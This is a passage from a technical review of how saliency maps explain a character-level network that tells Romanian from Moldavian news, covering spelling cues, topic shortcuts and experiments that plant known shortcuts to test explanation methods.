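The simplest way to get an exact map is to replace the network's two hidden layers with an average over positions, followed by a single output layer, and retrain. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then both give exact maps.

The average should cover only positions that contain text, in both training and testing, because padding would otherwise dilute the cues in short sentences. The map should come from the feature maps that enter the average, after the last squeeze-and-excitation block. Even then, each value in the map covers up to 69 characters if the third pooling step remains.

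Averaging discards the position of a cue, which should matter little for dialect cues such as *cînd*. Discarding position may even help, because a website that opens every article with the same phrase can be recognized partly by where that phrase appears. A researcher who wants to keep position can remove only the hidden layers and use HiResCAM, which is exact for a single fully connected layer.

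The best available estimate of how much accuracy is lost by switching to average pooling comes from *Squeezed Very Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Duque, Macêdo and colleagues, 2019), which shrank a much deeper character-level network. It replaced three fully connected layers with average pooling and one fully connected layer, and switched to a kind of convolution that needs less computation. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.3 points. On sorting news by topic, the deepest version dropped from 91.27% to 90.55%. Because the paper made both changes together, the share of the loss due to averaging is unknown. Its pooling also kept eight separate averages per filter, which preserves some information about position.

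If the Romanian network lost 1.3 points, its accuracy on articles would fall from 93.0% to 91.7%, adding about 77 errors on the test set. That loss seems acceptable for an exact map, but the map would explain the retrained network. To test whether it also applies to the original, a researcher could delete the words it highlights and check whether the original network's score also falls.

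## Reading the Romanian and Moldavian maps

Găman and Ionescu published twenty Grad-CAM maps, ten of Romanian sentences (R1 to R10) and ten of Moldavian ones (M1 to M10), and explained each in a few lines. From these readings they concluded that the articles contain dialect cues that people find hard to notice (H2). They added that the models occasionally rely on topic instead.

Grad-CAM is not guaranteed to be accurate on this network, and Găman and Ionescu report no test of whether its maps are faithful. Even an accurate map only marks a stretch of text, so a reader still has to decide why that stretch points to Romania or Moldova. The case for H2 depends on those decisions. The table groups the maps by the main cue that Găman and Ionescu name for each.

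| Cue | Maps | Wording they pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | M2, M3, M4, M6 | *mîna*, *făcîndu*, *sînt*, *mîncare*, *sfîrșit* |
| Preferred word | R1, R5, R9, R10, M9, M10 | *demarat*, *compania*, *torenți*, *valabile*, *companii*, *briefing*, *formațiune*, *condiționalități* |
| Set phrase | R2, R3, R7, R8, M1, M7, M8 | two sayings, *contra cost*, *coaliția la guvernare*, *cabinetul de miniștri*, *a ajuns în faliment*, *a avizat pozitiv* |
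| Subject | R4, R6, M5 | a protest in August 2018, the definition of family, *ale republicii* |

### Spelling

The four spelling maps are the most convincing. They highlight words with *î* in the middle, such as *mîna* ("hand"), *mîncare* ("food") and *sfîrșit* ("end"), which Romanian news sites normally write *mâna*, *mâncare* and *sfârșit*. M3 also has *sînt* ("are"), where Romanians write *sunt*. M3 is about what Facebook knows about its users, and M6 is about a flying car. Neither subject is specific to either country, so it is hard to see how the classifier could have used topic to identify the dialect.

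Some of the Romanian maps may show the same cue, although Găman and Ionescu don't mention it. R9, a flood warning, contains *sâmbătă* ("Saturday"), *pâraie* ("streams") and *râuri* ("rivers"), all spelled with *â*. Găman and Ionescu attribute the prediction to *valabile* ("valid"), which they consider rare in Moldova, and to *torenți* ("torrents"), which they believe Moldovans use only for file sharing. But a map position centred on *valabile* covers 51 characters, enough to include *torenți*, *pâraie* and *râuri*, so high values there could come from the spelling alone.

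R2 and R7 also contain an *â* that the other spelling norm would replace, in *câini* ("dogs") and *când* ("when"). In total, seven of the twenty sentences have a word that the two norms spell differently in this way, and the letter matches the country label each time.

R8 is a special case because it has no diacritics. It reads *bancherii nu stau cu mainile in san*, literally "bankers do not sit with their hands in their bosom", meaning they are not idle. Găman and Ionescu consider the saying Romanian. However, *mainile* and *san* are *mâinile* and *sân* without their accents, while the Moldovan spellings without accents would be *miinile* and *sin*. The missing accents could also indicate the source, if some Romanian sites omit them and the Moldovan sites do not.

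### How the two countries came to write *î* and *â*

The letters *î* and *â* stand for the same vowel, so *mîna* and *mâna* sound alike. In 1953 the Romanian Academy replaced *â* with *î* everywhere. A reform in 1964 brought *â* back, but only in *român* ("Romanian") and related words. In February 1993 the Academy voted to restore *â* inside words generally and to replace *sînt* with *sunt*, over the objections of many linguists.

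Soviet Moldova wrote the language in Cyrillic until 1989, then returned to the Latin alphabet when Romania still wrote *cînd* and *pînă*. Romania changed its spelling four years later, but many Moldovans kept the old spelling. The difference in the corpus therefore comes from a Romanian reform rather than a difference in speech, except perhaps in *sînt* and *sunt*, which sound different.

Official usage in Moldova was still changing in 2016. Early that year, a decision of the University of the Academy of Sciences of Moldova (2016) still used the old spelling *pînă* ("until") in setting a deadline of 11 April for doctoral grant applications. On 7 July the governing council of the Academy of Sciences of Moldova issued *Cu privire la aplicarea normelor ortografice ale scrierii lui „â” şi „sunt”* (2016), a decision on applying the rules for *â* and *sunt*. The word for "decision" has the old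 spelling in its heading, *HOTĂRÎRE*, and the new spelling in its first paragraph, *Hotărârii*. Seven weeks later the council used the new spelling, *HOTĂRÂRE*, in the heading of *Cu privire la aprobarea rezultatelor concursului proiectelor comune de cercetare* (2016), a decision on joint research projects.

The corpus includes news from August 2018 or later, since R4 is about a protest that month. By then Moldova's academy had moved away from the older norm that gives *mîncare*, though each Moldovan site's editor could presumably decide whether to switch. Some Romanian publications, including the sports daily *Gazeta Sporturilor*, also kept *î* after 1993, so Găman and Ionescu go too far in describing the spelling as used only in Moldavian.

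Without publisher labels, nobody can tell from the corpus whether the spelling is a dialect cue or a source cue. Either way, its reliability depends on when the text was written. A network that relied on it would probably label a Romanian newspaper from 1985 as Moldavian, and it would lose the cue as Moldovan sites adopted *â*.

The rule also has exceptions that make the maps harder to read. Romanians write *î* at the beginning or end of a word and after a prefix. M1 ends with *neînsoțiți* ("unaccompanied"), which has an *î* in the middle but is spelled the same in both countries. If a map shaded that word, a reader who knew only the simple rule would mistake it for a Moldavian spelling.

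### Preferred words

For most of the other maps, Găman and Ionescu argue that the highlighted words are known in both countries but used more in one. In R5 and R10 the network focuses on *compania* and *companii* ("company" and "companies"), and they report that Moldovan journalists tend to write *întreprindere* instead. In M9 they point to *formațiune* for a political party, where a Romanian would write *partid*, and to *briefing* for a short press conference.

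The published sentences contain exceptions. M6, a Moldavian sentence, uses *companiei*, and M9 uses *opțiunea partidului* for the party's position and later *formațiune* for the party. These exceptions are compatible with a preference, which only requires one country to use the word more often, but they mean that the strength of the cue depends on the size of that difference.

If *companie* appeared in 30% of Romanian sentences and 20% of Moldavian ones, finding it in a sentence would raise the probability of Romanian from 50% to only 60%. If *pînă* appeared in 20% of Moldavian sentences and 0.2% of Romanian ones, finding it would raise the probability of Moldavian from 50% to 99%. These frequencies are invented. Anyone can get the real ones by counting words in the corpus, but Găman and Ionescu give no counts. They refer to their own observations and to what they would write themselves.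 Both work in Bucharest, so their sense of Moldovan usage may be less reliable.

The counts should also be separate for each topic and, where possible, each publisher. Moldova has a legal form called *întreprindere de stat* ("state enterprise"), so a Moldovan preference for *întreprindere* could partly reflect how often its newspapers report on state-owned firms. *Condiționalități* ("conditions") in M10 could also reflect the topic. Găman and Ionescu would write *condiții*, but the sentence is about European experts helping to implement something, and "conditionalities" is standard European Union jargon in Romania too.

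The map for R1 can be interpreted in more than one way. It highlights the first four words, *ford a demarat producția* ("Ford has started production"). Găman and Ionescu identify *demarat* as the dialect cue, because they think a Moldovan would have written *început*. They suggest that the network may also highlight *producția* because Romanians use *demarat* in particular contexts. They do not discuss *ford*, a name that the masking missed. Ford had a car factory in the Romanian city of Craiova and none in Moldova, so a topic shortcut explains the highlight at least as well as dialect does.

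### Set phrases

Two of the phrases are fairly good candidates for dialect cues because they could appear in news from any country. R3 contains *contra cost* ("for a fee"), and M7 reports that a bank *a ajuns în faliment* (literally "reached bankruptcy"), where Găman and Ionescu would expect *a intrat* ("entered"). But the map of R3 highlights two separate groups of words, and Găman and Ionescu explain only one of them.

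R2 is harder to assign to a single cue. It uses *mai pe românește* ("to put it in plain Romanian") to introduce a saying about idle people, who "cut leaves for the dogs". Găman and Ionescu treat the whole proverb as predictive. But *românește* names the language of one country's majority and overlaps with the string *român*, which the string-based classifier weighted heavily. With the *â* in *câini*, the short sentence has three possible cues.

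M1 and M8 are both about government business, so their phrases may reflect institutions as much as dialect. M1 begins *cabinetul de miniștri a aprobat* ("the cabinet of ministers approved"). Găman and Ionescu consider *cabinetul de miniștri* a clear sign of Moldavian, since Romanians say *guvernul* ("the government"). M8 begins *guvernul a avizat pozitiv* (roughly, "the government gave a favourable opinion"). They consider *a avizat pozitiv* distinctive, since Romanians say *a aprobat*. But *guvernul* and *a aprobat*, which they give as the Romanian alternatives, also appear in these Moldavian sentences, in M8 and M1 respectively.

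Both sentences also mention "today's meeting" (*ședința de astăzi* in M8, *ședinței de astăzi* in M1). Moldovan sites may have taken such wording from government press releases. The network could then have learned one press office's style, or that reports of cabinet meetings worded this way come from Moldova.

A researcher could tell these explanations apart by looking at foreign news. If Moldovan journalists also write *cabinetul de miniștri* about the French or Japanese government, and Romanian journalists write *guvernul*, the phrase is a dialect cue. If Moldovans use it only for their own government, it is closer to a topic shortcut. The same check would help with *coaliția la guvernare* ("the governing coalition") in R7, for which Găman and Ionescu give the Moldovan equivalent *coaliția de guvernămînt*.

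### Subjects

Găman and Ionescu find no clear dialect pattern in three maps. R4 is about the protest in Bucharest on 10 August 2018, which dominated Romanian news for months, though Găman and Ionescu allow that Romanians might prefer *miting* ("rally") to *protest*. R6 is about the definition of family as a new campaign theme. Romania held a constitutional referendum on that definition in October 2018. M5 refers to places *ale republicii* ("of the republic").

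They explain M5 by saying that Romania was a republic only under communism. But Romania is still a republic. It dropped the word from its official name in 1989, while Moldova's official name is the Republic of Moldova. The phrase is therefore probably a reference to Moldova that masking missed because it contains no name.

Other sentences contain similar clues that Găman and Ionescu do not discuss. R9 ends with *județe* ("counties"), and R10 contains *firmă privată românească* ("private Romanian firm"). M9 is a call for citizens to vote on 3 June, the date of the 2018 mayoral runoff in Moldova's capital. Adding R1, M1 and M10, where the subject or institution offers an alternative explanation, brings the total to nine of the twenty sentences with a plausible country-specific clue.

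The count of nine out of twenty shows that another reader of the same sentences could reasonably reach a much higher figure than three. It is not an estimate of how often the network relied on topic, because Grad-CAM may not have highlighted some of these words, and a word can be present without affecting the score.

### What the string-based classifier adds

Butnaru and Ionescu had earlier listed some of the strings to which their string-based classifier gave the most weight. This evidence is more direct than a saliency map. The classifier's score is a weighted sum over six-character strings,

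score(*x*) = Σₛ *w*ₛ · inₛ(*x*)

where inₛ(*x*) is 1 if the string *s* occurs anywhere in the text *x* and 0 otherwise. A string's weight is exactly what its presence adds to the score. No gradient, averaging or stretching comes between the model and the reader.

The table gives the words that contain the listed strings.

| | Moldavian | Romanian |
|---|---|---|
| Names left in | *Pămînt* ("Earth"), *Moldova* (two different strings), *cîteva* ("some"), *cuvîntul* ("the word") | *România*, *news.ro*, *Pământ* ("Earth"), *Niculescu* (a surname), *București* ("Bucharest") |
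| Names masked | *sînt* ("am" or "are"), *cînd* ("when"), *decît* ("than"), *tenismen* ("tennis player"), *pînă* ("until") | *românesc* ("Romanian"), *județ* ("county"), *când* ("when"), *firme* ("companies"), *vorbi* ("talk") |

After masking, four of the five Moldavian strings involve *î*. Three of these, *sînt*, *cînd* and *pînă*, are four-letter words that fill the six-character string exactly when the spaces around them are counted, so the location is not in doubt, as it is with a 51-character window. Moldavians prefer the word *tenismen*, where Romanians write *jucător de tenis*.

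The Romanian list is more mixed. *Când* is a spelling cue, but *românesc* and *județ* are closer to topic shortcuts. *Firme* could reflect a word preference, or Romanian sites may publish more business news of a certain kind. The maps are similarly uneven, since all four that Găman and Ionescu explain by spelling are Moldavian. An *î* inside a word may be strong evidence that a sentence is Moldavian, but the classifier often has to recognise Romanian sentences in other ways.

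The two methods agree best on spelling. *Sînt* appears both in M3 and in the list of strings, and the other highlighted words follow the same pattern. Since the two classifiers work differently, this is good evidence that the corpus contains a consistent spelling difference and that both classifiers can use it. If spelling counts as dialect, the corpus contains dialect cues, and H2 is true at least in that limited sense.

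The two papers' readings of the maps are less independent than their models. Ionescu co-wrote both papers and had already pointed out the *î* pattern in the first, so Găman and Ionescu knew to look for it in the maps. Both classifiers also learned from the same ten websites, so if the spelling is really the house style of two Moldovan publishers, both would have learned it.

The lists do not include *demarat*, *contra cost* or *a avizat pozitiv*, but Butnaru and Ionescu gave only a few examples, so these omissions mean little. A researcher could test whether each phrase is a cue for the string-based classifier by retraining it and adding up the weights of all the six-character strings in the phrase. A large total in the expected direction would support the reading, while a total near zero would suggest that the phrase is a poor cue or that the network had learned a pattern the string-based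 classifier had not.

### Different evidence from tweets

Găman and Ionescu also base H2 on the classifiers' accuracy on tweets. But all twenty maps show news sentences, and the network that produced them did clearly worse on tweets than the string-based SVM. The maps may therefore not show the features that help the better models transfer to tweets. The cues they do show may even be the ones that fail on tweets, where many people leave out accent marks.

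In *Applying Multilingual and Monolingual Transformer-Based Models for Dialect Identification*, Popa and Ștefănescu (2020) trained two versions of Romanian BERT on the news corpus, split into 366,628 sentences. These models reached F1 scores of 0.746 and 0.763 on the test tweets. An ensemble of these and three multilingual models scored 0.775 and took second place in the 2020 competition.

To explain the predictions, the researchers used attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others inside the model. They averaged the attention each token received over all 12 layers and 12 attention heads, separately for tweets that the model labelled Romanian and Moldavian, and ranked tokens by the difference between the two averages. The results were very different from the Grad-CAM readings. Tokens leaning towards Romanian included *Volei* ("volleyball"), *virus* and *Bărbat*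 ("man"), and those leaning towards Moldavian included *YouTube*, *autobuze* ("buses") and *grădinițe* ("kindergartens"). *YouTube* occurred 96 times in tweets labelled Moldavian and 6 times in tweets labelled Romanian, possibly because a few accounts shared many videos.

Popa and Ștefănescu, both native speakers of Romanian, thought these tokens related more to media trends than to grammar. That seems to contradict H2, but their method was likely to miss the spelling cue because it included only tokens that occurred in tweets with both predicted labels. A spelling found only in tweets labelled Moldavian would not appear. Several of the tokens they list occurred only once under each label. Attention also shows where a model takes information from, not what raised the score. The result is a reason to doubt that the news maps explain the tweets, but only weak evidence about which cues the models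 used in the tweets.

### Do twenty maps support the conclusion?

Găman and Ionescu conclude that dialect patterns explain the models' effectiveness "in large part". This is a claim about proportions, so it matters how they chose the twenty sentences. Their paper went through three versions between July 2020 and November 2021. In the final one, they give no rule for choosing the sentences and don't specify whether the maps come from the network trained on full articles or the one trained on first sentences.

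If the twenty maps were a random sample and three showed the network relying on subject, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of decisions that rely on subject would be about 5% to 36%. This interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that all twenty maps were read correctly.

The sample seems not to have been random. Găman and Ionescu discuss no misclassified sentences, although the sentence-level network gets 22% of its test sentences wrong. If all twenty predictions were correct, a random sample of test sentences would produce that result only about 0.7% of the time (0.78²⁰). They may have drawn at random from only the correct predictions, but then the maps don't show how the network fails.

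Four of the ten Moldavian sentences in the published maps contain a visible *î* spelling. A Romanian reader who noticed it and knew what it meant should recognise those sentences as Moldovan. In the human test, however, volunteers answered "Moldavian" for about 40% of the Moldavian sentences and 33% of the Romanian ones. If they guessed at the same rate for both countries when they recognised no cue, they recognised one in only about one Moldavian sentence in ten. Either the published maps contain more *î* spellings than usual, or the volunteers overlooked an obvious clue. Counting the spelling in the 120 test sentences would show which.

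A further weakness is that Găman and Ionescu knew each sentence's label and saw the highlights before they looked for an explanation. Their stated aim was to explain why the highlighted features "also make sense from a human perspective". A fluent speaker who knows the label can often find some word in a highlight several words long that sounds typical of one country. In M10, they could interpret only one highlighted pattern, and they counted the sentence as dialectal on that basis.

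They report that many of the patterns were new to them and to the volunteers. They think this explains the low human scores, and it may, since small differences in word frequency are hard to notice. But a mistaken reading of the maps would also suggest preferences that no native speaker had noticed. Only counts from the corpus, or better, from other publications, can show which explanation is right.

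### A better way to read the maps

A researcher repeating the study should choose the sentences at random from the test set before computing any maps. About 200 would give a useful estimate. If 15% of the maps showed reliance on topic, as in the published set, the 95% interval would narrow to about 11% to 21%. The sample would also contain about 44 errors by the sentence-level network, which should be examined as closely as the correct predictions. For example, if the network labels a Romanian report on a Moldovan election as Moldavian, the map may reveal a reliance on topic that is not visible in correct predictions.

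The coders who interpret the maps should include both Moldovans and Romanians, and should not know the labels or predictions. The researcher could give them only excerpts from each sentence, some highlighted by the map and others of equal length from unhighlighted parts. Each coder would guess which country an excerpt came from and name the cue. If coders found as many "dialect cues" in the unhighlighted excerpts as in the highlighted ones, their explanations would depend more on their own ingenuity than on the map.

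The categories also need fixing in advance. A workable list would be spelling, preferred word, set phrase, subject or institution, publisher's format (including missing accents and placeholders) and no identifiable cue. Coders should be able to choose more than one, because *cabinetul de miniștri* may belong under both phrase and institution. Two coders should classify every stretch independently, and the researcher should report how far they agree beyond chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

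κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is usually calculated for a single category per item, so the researcher would compute it separately for each category. If two coders agreed on whether a cue was a set phrase in 80% of cases and chance alone would produce 40%, kappa would be 0.67. A much lower value would mean that the category was too vague for the counts to be useful.

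Coders can still be wrong about usage, especially when one country only slightly prefers a word. For every word or phrase they call a dialect cue, the researcher should count how often it and its alternative appear in each country, within each topic and on each site. *Demarat* would count as a dialect cue if Romanian sites preferred it to *început* in sports and culture as well as in business news. If the preference came only from reports about factories, the word would be classified under subject.

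## How well saliency exposes a shortcut planted on purpose

Careful coding can establish whether readers agree about a highlighted word, but not whether the network used it. Nobody has a list of the cues the Romanian network relies on, so its saliency maps can't be checked against one. To have a known cue to check against, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the trained model depends on it, and see whether it stands out in the saliency maps.

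### Planted tokens in English text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1" that never occurred in the original texts. They enlarged each training set by 20% with copies of real texts, inserted the tokens at random places in the copies and set the labels according to the tokens. In the simplest version, "#0" always meant one label and "#1" the other. In a harder version, these tokens affected the label only if a second special token was also present. In a third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

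The models trained on data with the planted tokens learned the shortcut. On test texts where only those tokens predicted the label, they scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. A faithful saliency method should therefore rank the planted tokens first.

The table shows the share of planted tokens in film reviews that each method ranked first, or in the first two places when a pair was planted. The LSTM is a recurrent network. Gradient length is the size of the gradient at each token. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

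| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

All four methods found a single-token shortcut almost perfectly in the LSTM, but none did well when the shortcut needed two tokens. Gradient length was the best method for BERT but among the weaker ones for the LSTM. Testing only single-token shortcuts in an LSTM would not have revealed either problem.

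Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Using the mean of the gradient's values at each token, instead of the gradient's length, lowered BERT's score on single tokens from 0.99 to about 0.4, presumably because positive and negative values cancel. Grad-CAM's average over positions has a similar weakness. For integrated gradients on BERT, representing the empty input with BERT's mask token instead of zeros raised the score from 0.59 to 0.99. Gradient length is never negative, so it cannot show which country a word points to, which is a drawback for dialect work.

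Bastings and colleagues tested neither Grad-CAM nor a convolutional network, so their scores don't transfer to the Romanian maps. Results from English may not transfer to Romanian either. In *ICE* (2026), a measure of faithfulness ranged from 12.0% to 82.7% depending on the model, language, dataset and way of running the test. One of several causes was that splitting a word into many tokens spreads its score thinly over them, and a method that scores single letters splits words as finely as possible.

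### Rare and unreliable shortcuts

An invented token that always predicts the label is easier to find than most natural cues. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a more realistic cue by inserting one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, an older language model, to classify the reviews.

Names that appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews caused serious errors. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the researchers inserted the "negative" actor's name, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they inserted the "positive" one. When each name occurred in 0.1% of the reviews and matched its usual label only 80% of the time, accuracy still dropped by 4 points.

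Someone reading the maps could easily miss such a rare cue. If it occurs in 0.3% of the test texts, a random sample of twenty maps has about a 6% chance of including it at least once, and a sample of 200 has about a 45% chance. Such a shortcut could explain only a little of the Romanian network's 93.0% accuracy, but it could make the network fail badly on particular articles.

Eshuijs and colleagues also compared three methods of detecting shortcuts by checking how well each method's scores separated the planted name from a random name inserted into the same review. LIME and their own method both did better than integrated gradients. Their method traces the influence of individual attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens). It needs one run of the model per text, where LIME needed 3,000, but it can't be used on the Romanian network, which has no attention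 heads. For this comparison, the researcher must also already suspect names and know where they are.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations expose a shortcut that the user doesn't already know about. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

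To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class tied to the signal. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched and "normal" if fewer than 10% did. They then compared maps from both kinds of network, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

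When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the maps highlighted it fairly well. For the hand X-rays, four gradient-based methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. But the methods also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. For the dog photographs, the maps from plain gradients resembled the ideal map slightly more in normal networks (0.76) than in spurious ones (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that a network used it. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

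Someone who doesn't know about the tag may examine only images without it. On such images, three of the four methods gave rather different maps for spurious and normal networks, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42. That difference is little help to a practitioner, who has no normal network for comparison and can't tell which features of a single map are suspicious.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who hadn't been warned about spurious signals gave the spurious models a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. Among participants who had been warned, the median was still 3 with saliency maps and fell to 2 only with TCAV, which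 measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user chooses. TCAV needs example images of the concept, so it works only for a shortcut somebody has already thought of.

These experiments used images. The later *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less pessimistic and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still lists detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability research.

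The twenty Romanian maps confirmed a cue that Ionescu already knew, the *î* spellings, and also suggested new ones, the preferences for *demarat* and *a avizat pozitiv*. The planted-shortcut experiments support using maps to confirm known cues much more strongly than using them to discover new ones, so the new cues need more independent evidence than the spelling does.

Another way to find shortcuts is to search the texts before examining the model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model read training examples without their labels and propose patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any text. They kept patterns that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then edited the patterns out of texts to see whether the classifier's predictions changed.

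Ravuru and Srivastava tested their method on a task where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns, BERT used nine and a related model, RoBERTa, used six. Neither model used one pattern that was strongly associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 10. For the Romanian corpus, the method could easily produce rules such as "contains *î* between two consonants" or "uses straight quotation marks". But they acknowledge that it can't detect topic or general style, because neither can be written as such a rule.

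### Characters with a known function

Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, studied a character-level CNN that reads one word at a time and predicts its grammatical features, such as gender and number. They used contextual decomposition rather than Grad-CAM. This method splits each filter's output into a part due to chosen characters and a part due to all the others, then tracks both parts through to the prediction score.

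They first planted an artificial character at the start of Spanish words. When it appeared on every singular word and no plural one, it received the highest score in every case. As they made the artificial character less reliable, the word's real ending received the highest score more often. When it was equally common in both classes, it no longer mattered. The method could therefore track a gradual change in what the network had learned.

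Godin and colleagues then used words that linguists had divided by hand. In the Spanish *económicas* ("economic"), the *a* marks feminine gender and the *s* marks the plural. They checked, in 278 Finnish, 340 Spanish and 137 Swedish cases, whether the highest-scoring stretch of letters was the one the linguists had marked. For the CNN and a recurrent network, one of the top two stretches was correct in 76% to 93% of cases, depending on the language and the network. For a one-letter ending in an eight-letter word, two random guesses would include the correct letter 25% of the time.

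Some of the mismatches reflected what the network had learned rather than errors of the method. Swedish *na* occurs only after certain plural endings, so it reliably indicates a plural. The linguists had assigned the plural to the ending before *na*, but the network had learned to use *na* as well. Linguistic knowledge is therefore an imperfect standard for judging the method, because a network may use a by-product of the feature that linguists describe. A Romanian network could likewise rely on a letter sequence that usually accompanies a Moldovan spelling.

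The method also showed which letters counted against a label. The Spanish verb *gusta* ("likes") ends in *a*, which the network treats as a sign of a feminine word. The network still classified the verb correctly because the letters *gust* counted against "feminine". A map restricted to positive values would have shown only the misleading *a*.

These results are encouraging for character-level saliency but provide little evidence about Grad-CAM on news. The network took each filter's highest output over a single word and passed these outputs to one final layer. Its filters covered at most six characters, while each value in the Romanian map depends on 51.

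### Dialect words from trained classifiers

In *Extracting Lexical Features from Dialects via Interpretable Dialect Classifiers*, Xie, Ahia and colleagues (2024) used explanations to find dialect words, much as Găman and Ionescu did. They trained classifiers based on a multilingual language model to distinguish varieties of Mandarin, Italian and Low Saxon (a group of dialects in northern Germany and the Netherlands). They then removed one word at a time from each sentence and recorded how much the probability of the predicted label changed.

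To move from explaining single sentences to explaining whole dialects, the researchers discarded explanations of wrong predictions and words that appeared in the explanations for both dialects. They ranked the remaining words with a standard formula that favors words frequent in some texts and rare in others. People who knew both dialects then judged the top twenty words for each.

| Extracted for | Belongs to that variety | Belongs to both | Belongs to the other |
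|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland Mandarin | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Taiwan Mandarin | 89.5% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Sicilian | 45.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% |
| Italian | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0% |

The ranking formula alone, without a classifier, gave 70% for Mainland Mandarin and 60% for Taiwan Mandarin, so the explanations helped. But the Mandarin test was easy, because Mainland China uses simplified characters and Taiwan uses traditional ones. The two sets of sentences were also translations of the same English Wikipedia texts, so topic could hardly separate them.

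Topic could separate the Sicilian texts, which came from Wikipedia, from the Italian ones, which came from European Parliament proceedings. More than a third of the words extracted for each variety belonged to both, as one would expect if the classifier used subject or genre. The overlap could also reflect vocabulary the two languages share, and only one person judged this pair. Still, MOROCO is closer to the Sicilian and Italian data than to the Mandarin data, because its two halves also come from different sources and cover different events.

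Xie and colleagues also checked how often the explanations included words that linguists already considered distinctive. The average rate for known Mandarin words was 39.1% for the mainland and 33.1% for Taiwan. In the Eastphalian dialect of Low Saxon, the explanations included the pronouns *mik* and *dik* in about half of their occurrences. A sentence may contain several other good cues, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the explanation failed.

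Verb endings were harder. Some Low Saxon dialects have a present-tense plural in *-et* and others in *-en*. Words ending in *-et* entered the explanations only 1% of the time for the dialects with that plural, but 24% for the others. Xie and colleagues suspect that too many unrelated words end in *-et*. The same problem could affect the Romanian case, where the best-supported cue is a single letter. A count of highlighted words with *î* would also include *neînsoțiți*, which both countries spell the same way.

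### Can people pick the better model?

As described earlier, Grad-CAM-Text scored near zero when Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked people to choose the better of two networks from the networks' highlights. The result on scientific abstracts is especially relevant here because of how they built the worse networks.

For product reviews, the researchers stopped training the worse network early. For scientific abstracts, they trained it on narrow subjects, using only papers on language processing for "computer science", dynamical systems for "mathematics" and quantum physics for "physics". Its F1 on abstracts from all subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.94 for the better network. This training in effect planted a topic shortcut, which participants with a background in these fields couldn't recognise from the Grad-CAM-Text highlights.

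Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score back layer by layer, did somewhat better. The phrases it highlighted scored 0.12 on the abstracts, on the scale from −1 to 1. They scored 0.24 when both networks had labelled the abstract correctly and about zero when both were wrong. The highlights were therefore least helpful for the errors, where a bad cue would matter most.

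People's judgments also depended on things unrelated to the networks. When two explanations were about equally good, people preferred the one with more highlighted text. Some rated a network lower because a highlighted phrase ran across the end of a sentence. On the product reviews, people judging the same question agreed little more than they would have by chance.

*Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) reports a study in which people saw how often an odd-looking word occurred with each label. They became more willing to accept that the word was predictive, but not significantly better at giving a valid reason why. Readers who see word counts for *demarat* could likewise accept it as a dialect word without asking whether it reflects topic instead.

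### Why topic is harder to expose

A planted token is in one place and has one meaning, while topic is usually spread over many ordinary words that are each weak evidence. Suppose a Moldovan article contains forty words about national politics that each raise the difference between the two class scores by 0.1, and the word *cînd*, which raises it by 2. If these effects are additive, topic contributes 4 and dialect 2.

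Even a perfectly accurate word-by-word map would mislead readers. *Cînd* would have twenty times the value of any political word, so on a scale of ten equal shades, it would be the darkest word in the article and all forty political words would have the palest shade. Readers would conclude that the network relied on dialect, although topic alone would have given a 98% probability of Moldavian, compared with 88% for *cînd* alone.

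Grad-CAM's wide windows would combine some of the weak words, since 51 characters hold about eight words. But the reader would then see a pale band over ordinary prose and have little reason to call it a topic shortcut. In the image experiments with the blurred background, no single spot looked wrong either.

Saliency can reveal that a classifier relies on topic when the topic cues are concentrated in a few strong words. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) used saliency scores to choose which words to alter in test texts, and the resulting failures included over-reliance on names and topical keywords. Masking removes many such words from MOROCO. The remaining topic cues are more likely to be spread across many words, which makes them harder to see.

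A single word can also be evidence of both dialect and topic. The network may associate *tenismen* with Moldova because Moldovans prefer the word, or because their sites publish more tennis news. Either reason would produce the same shading, because the map gives the word one value and can't divide it between the two.

### A planted-cue test for Romanian

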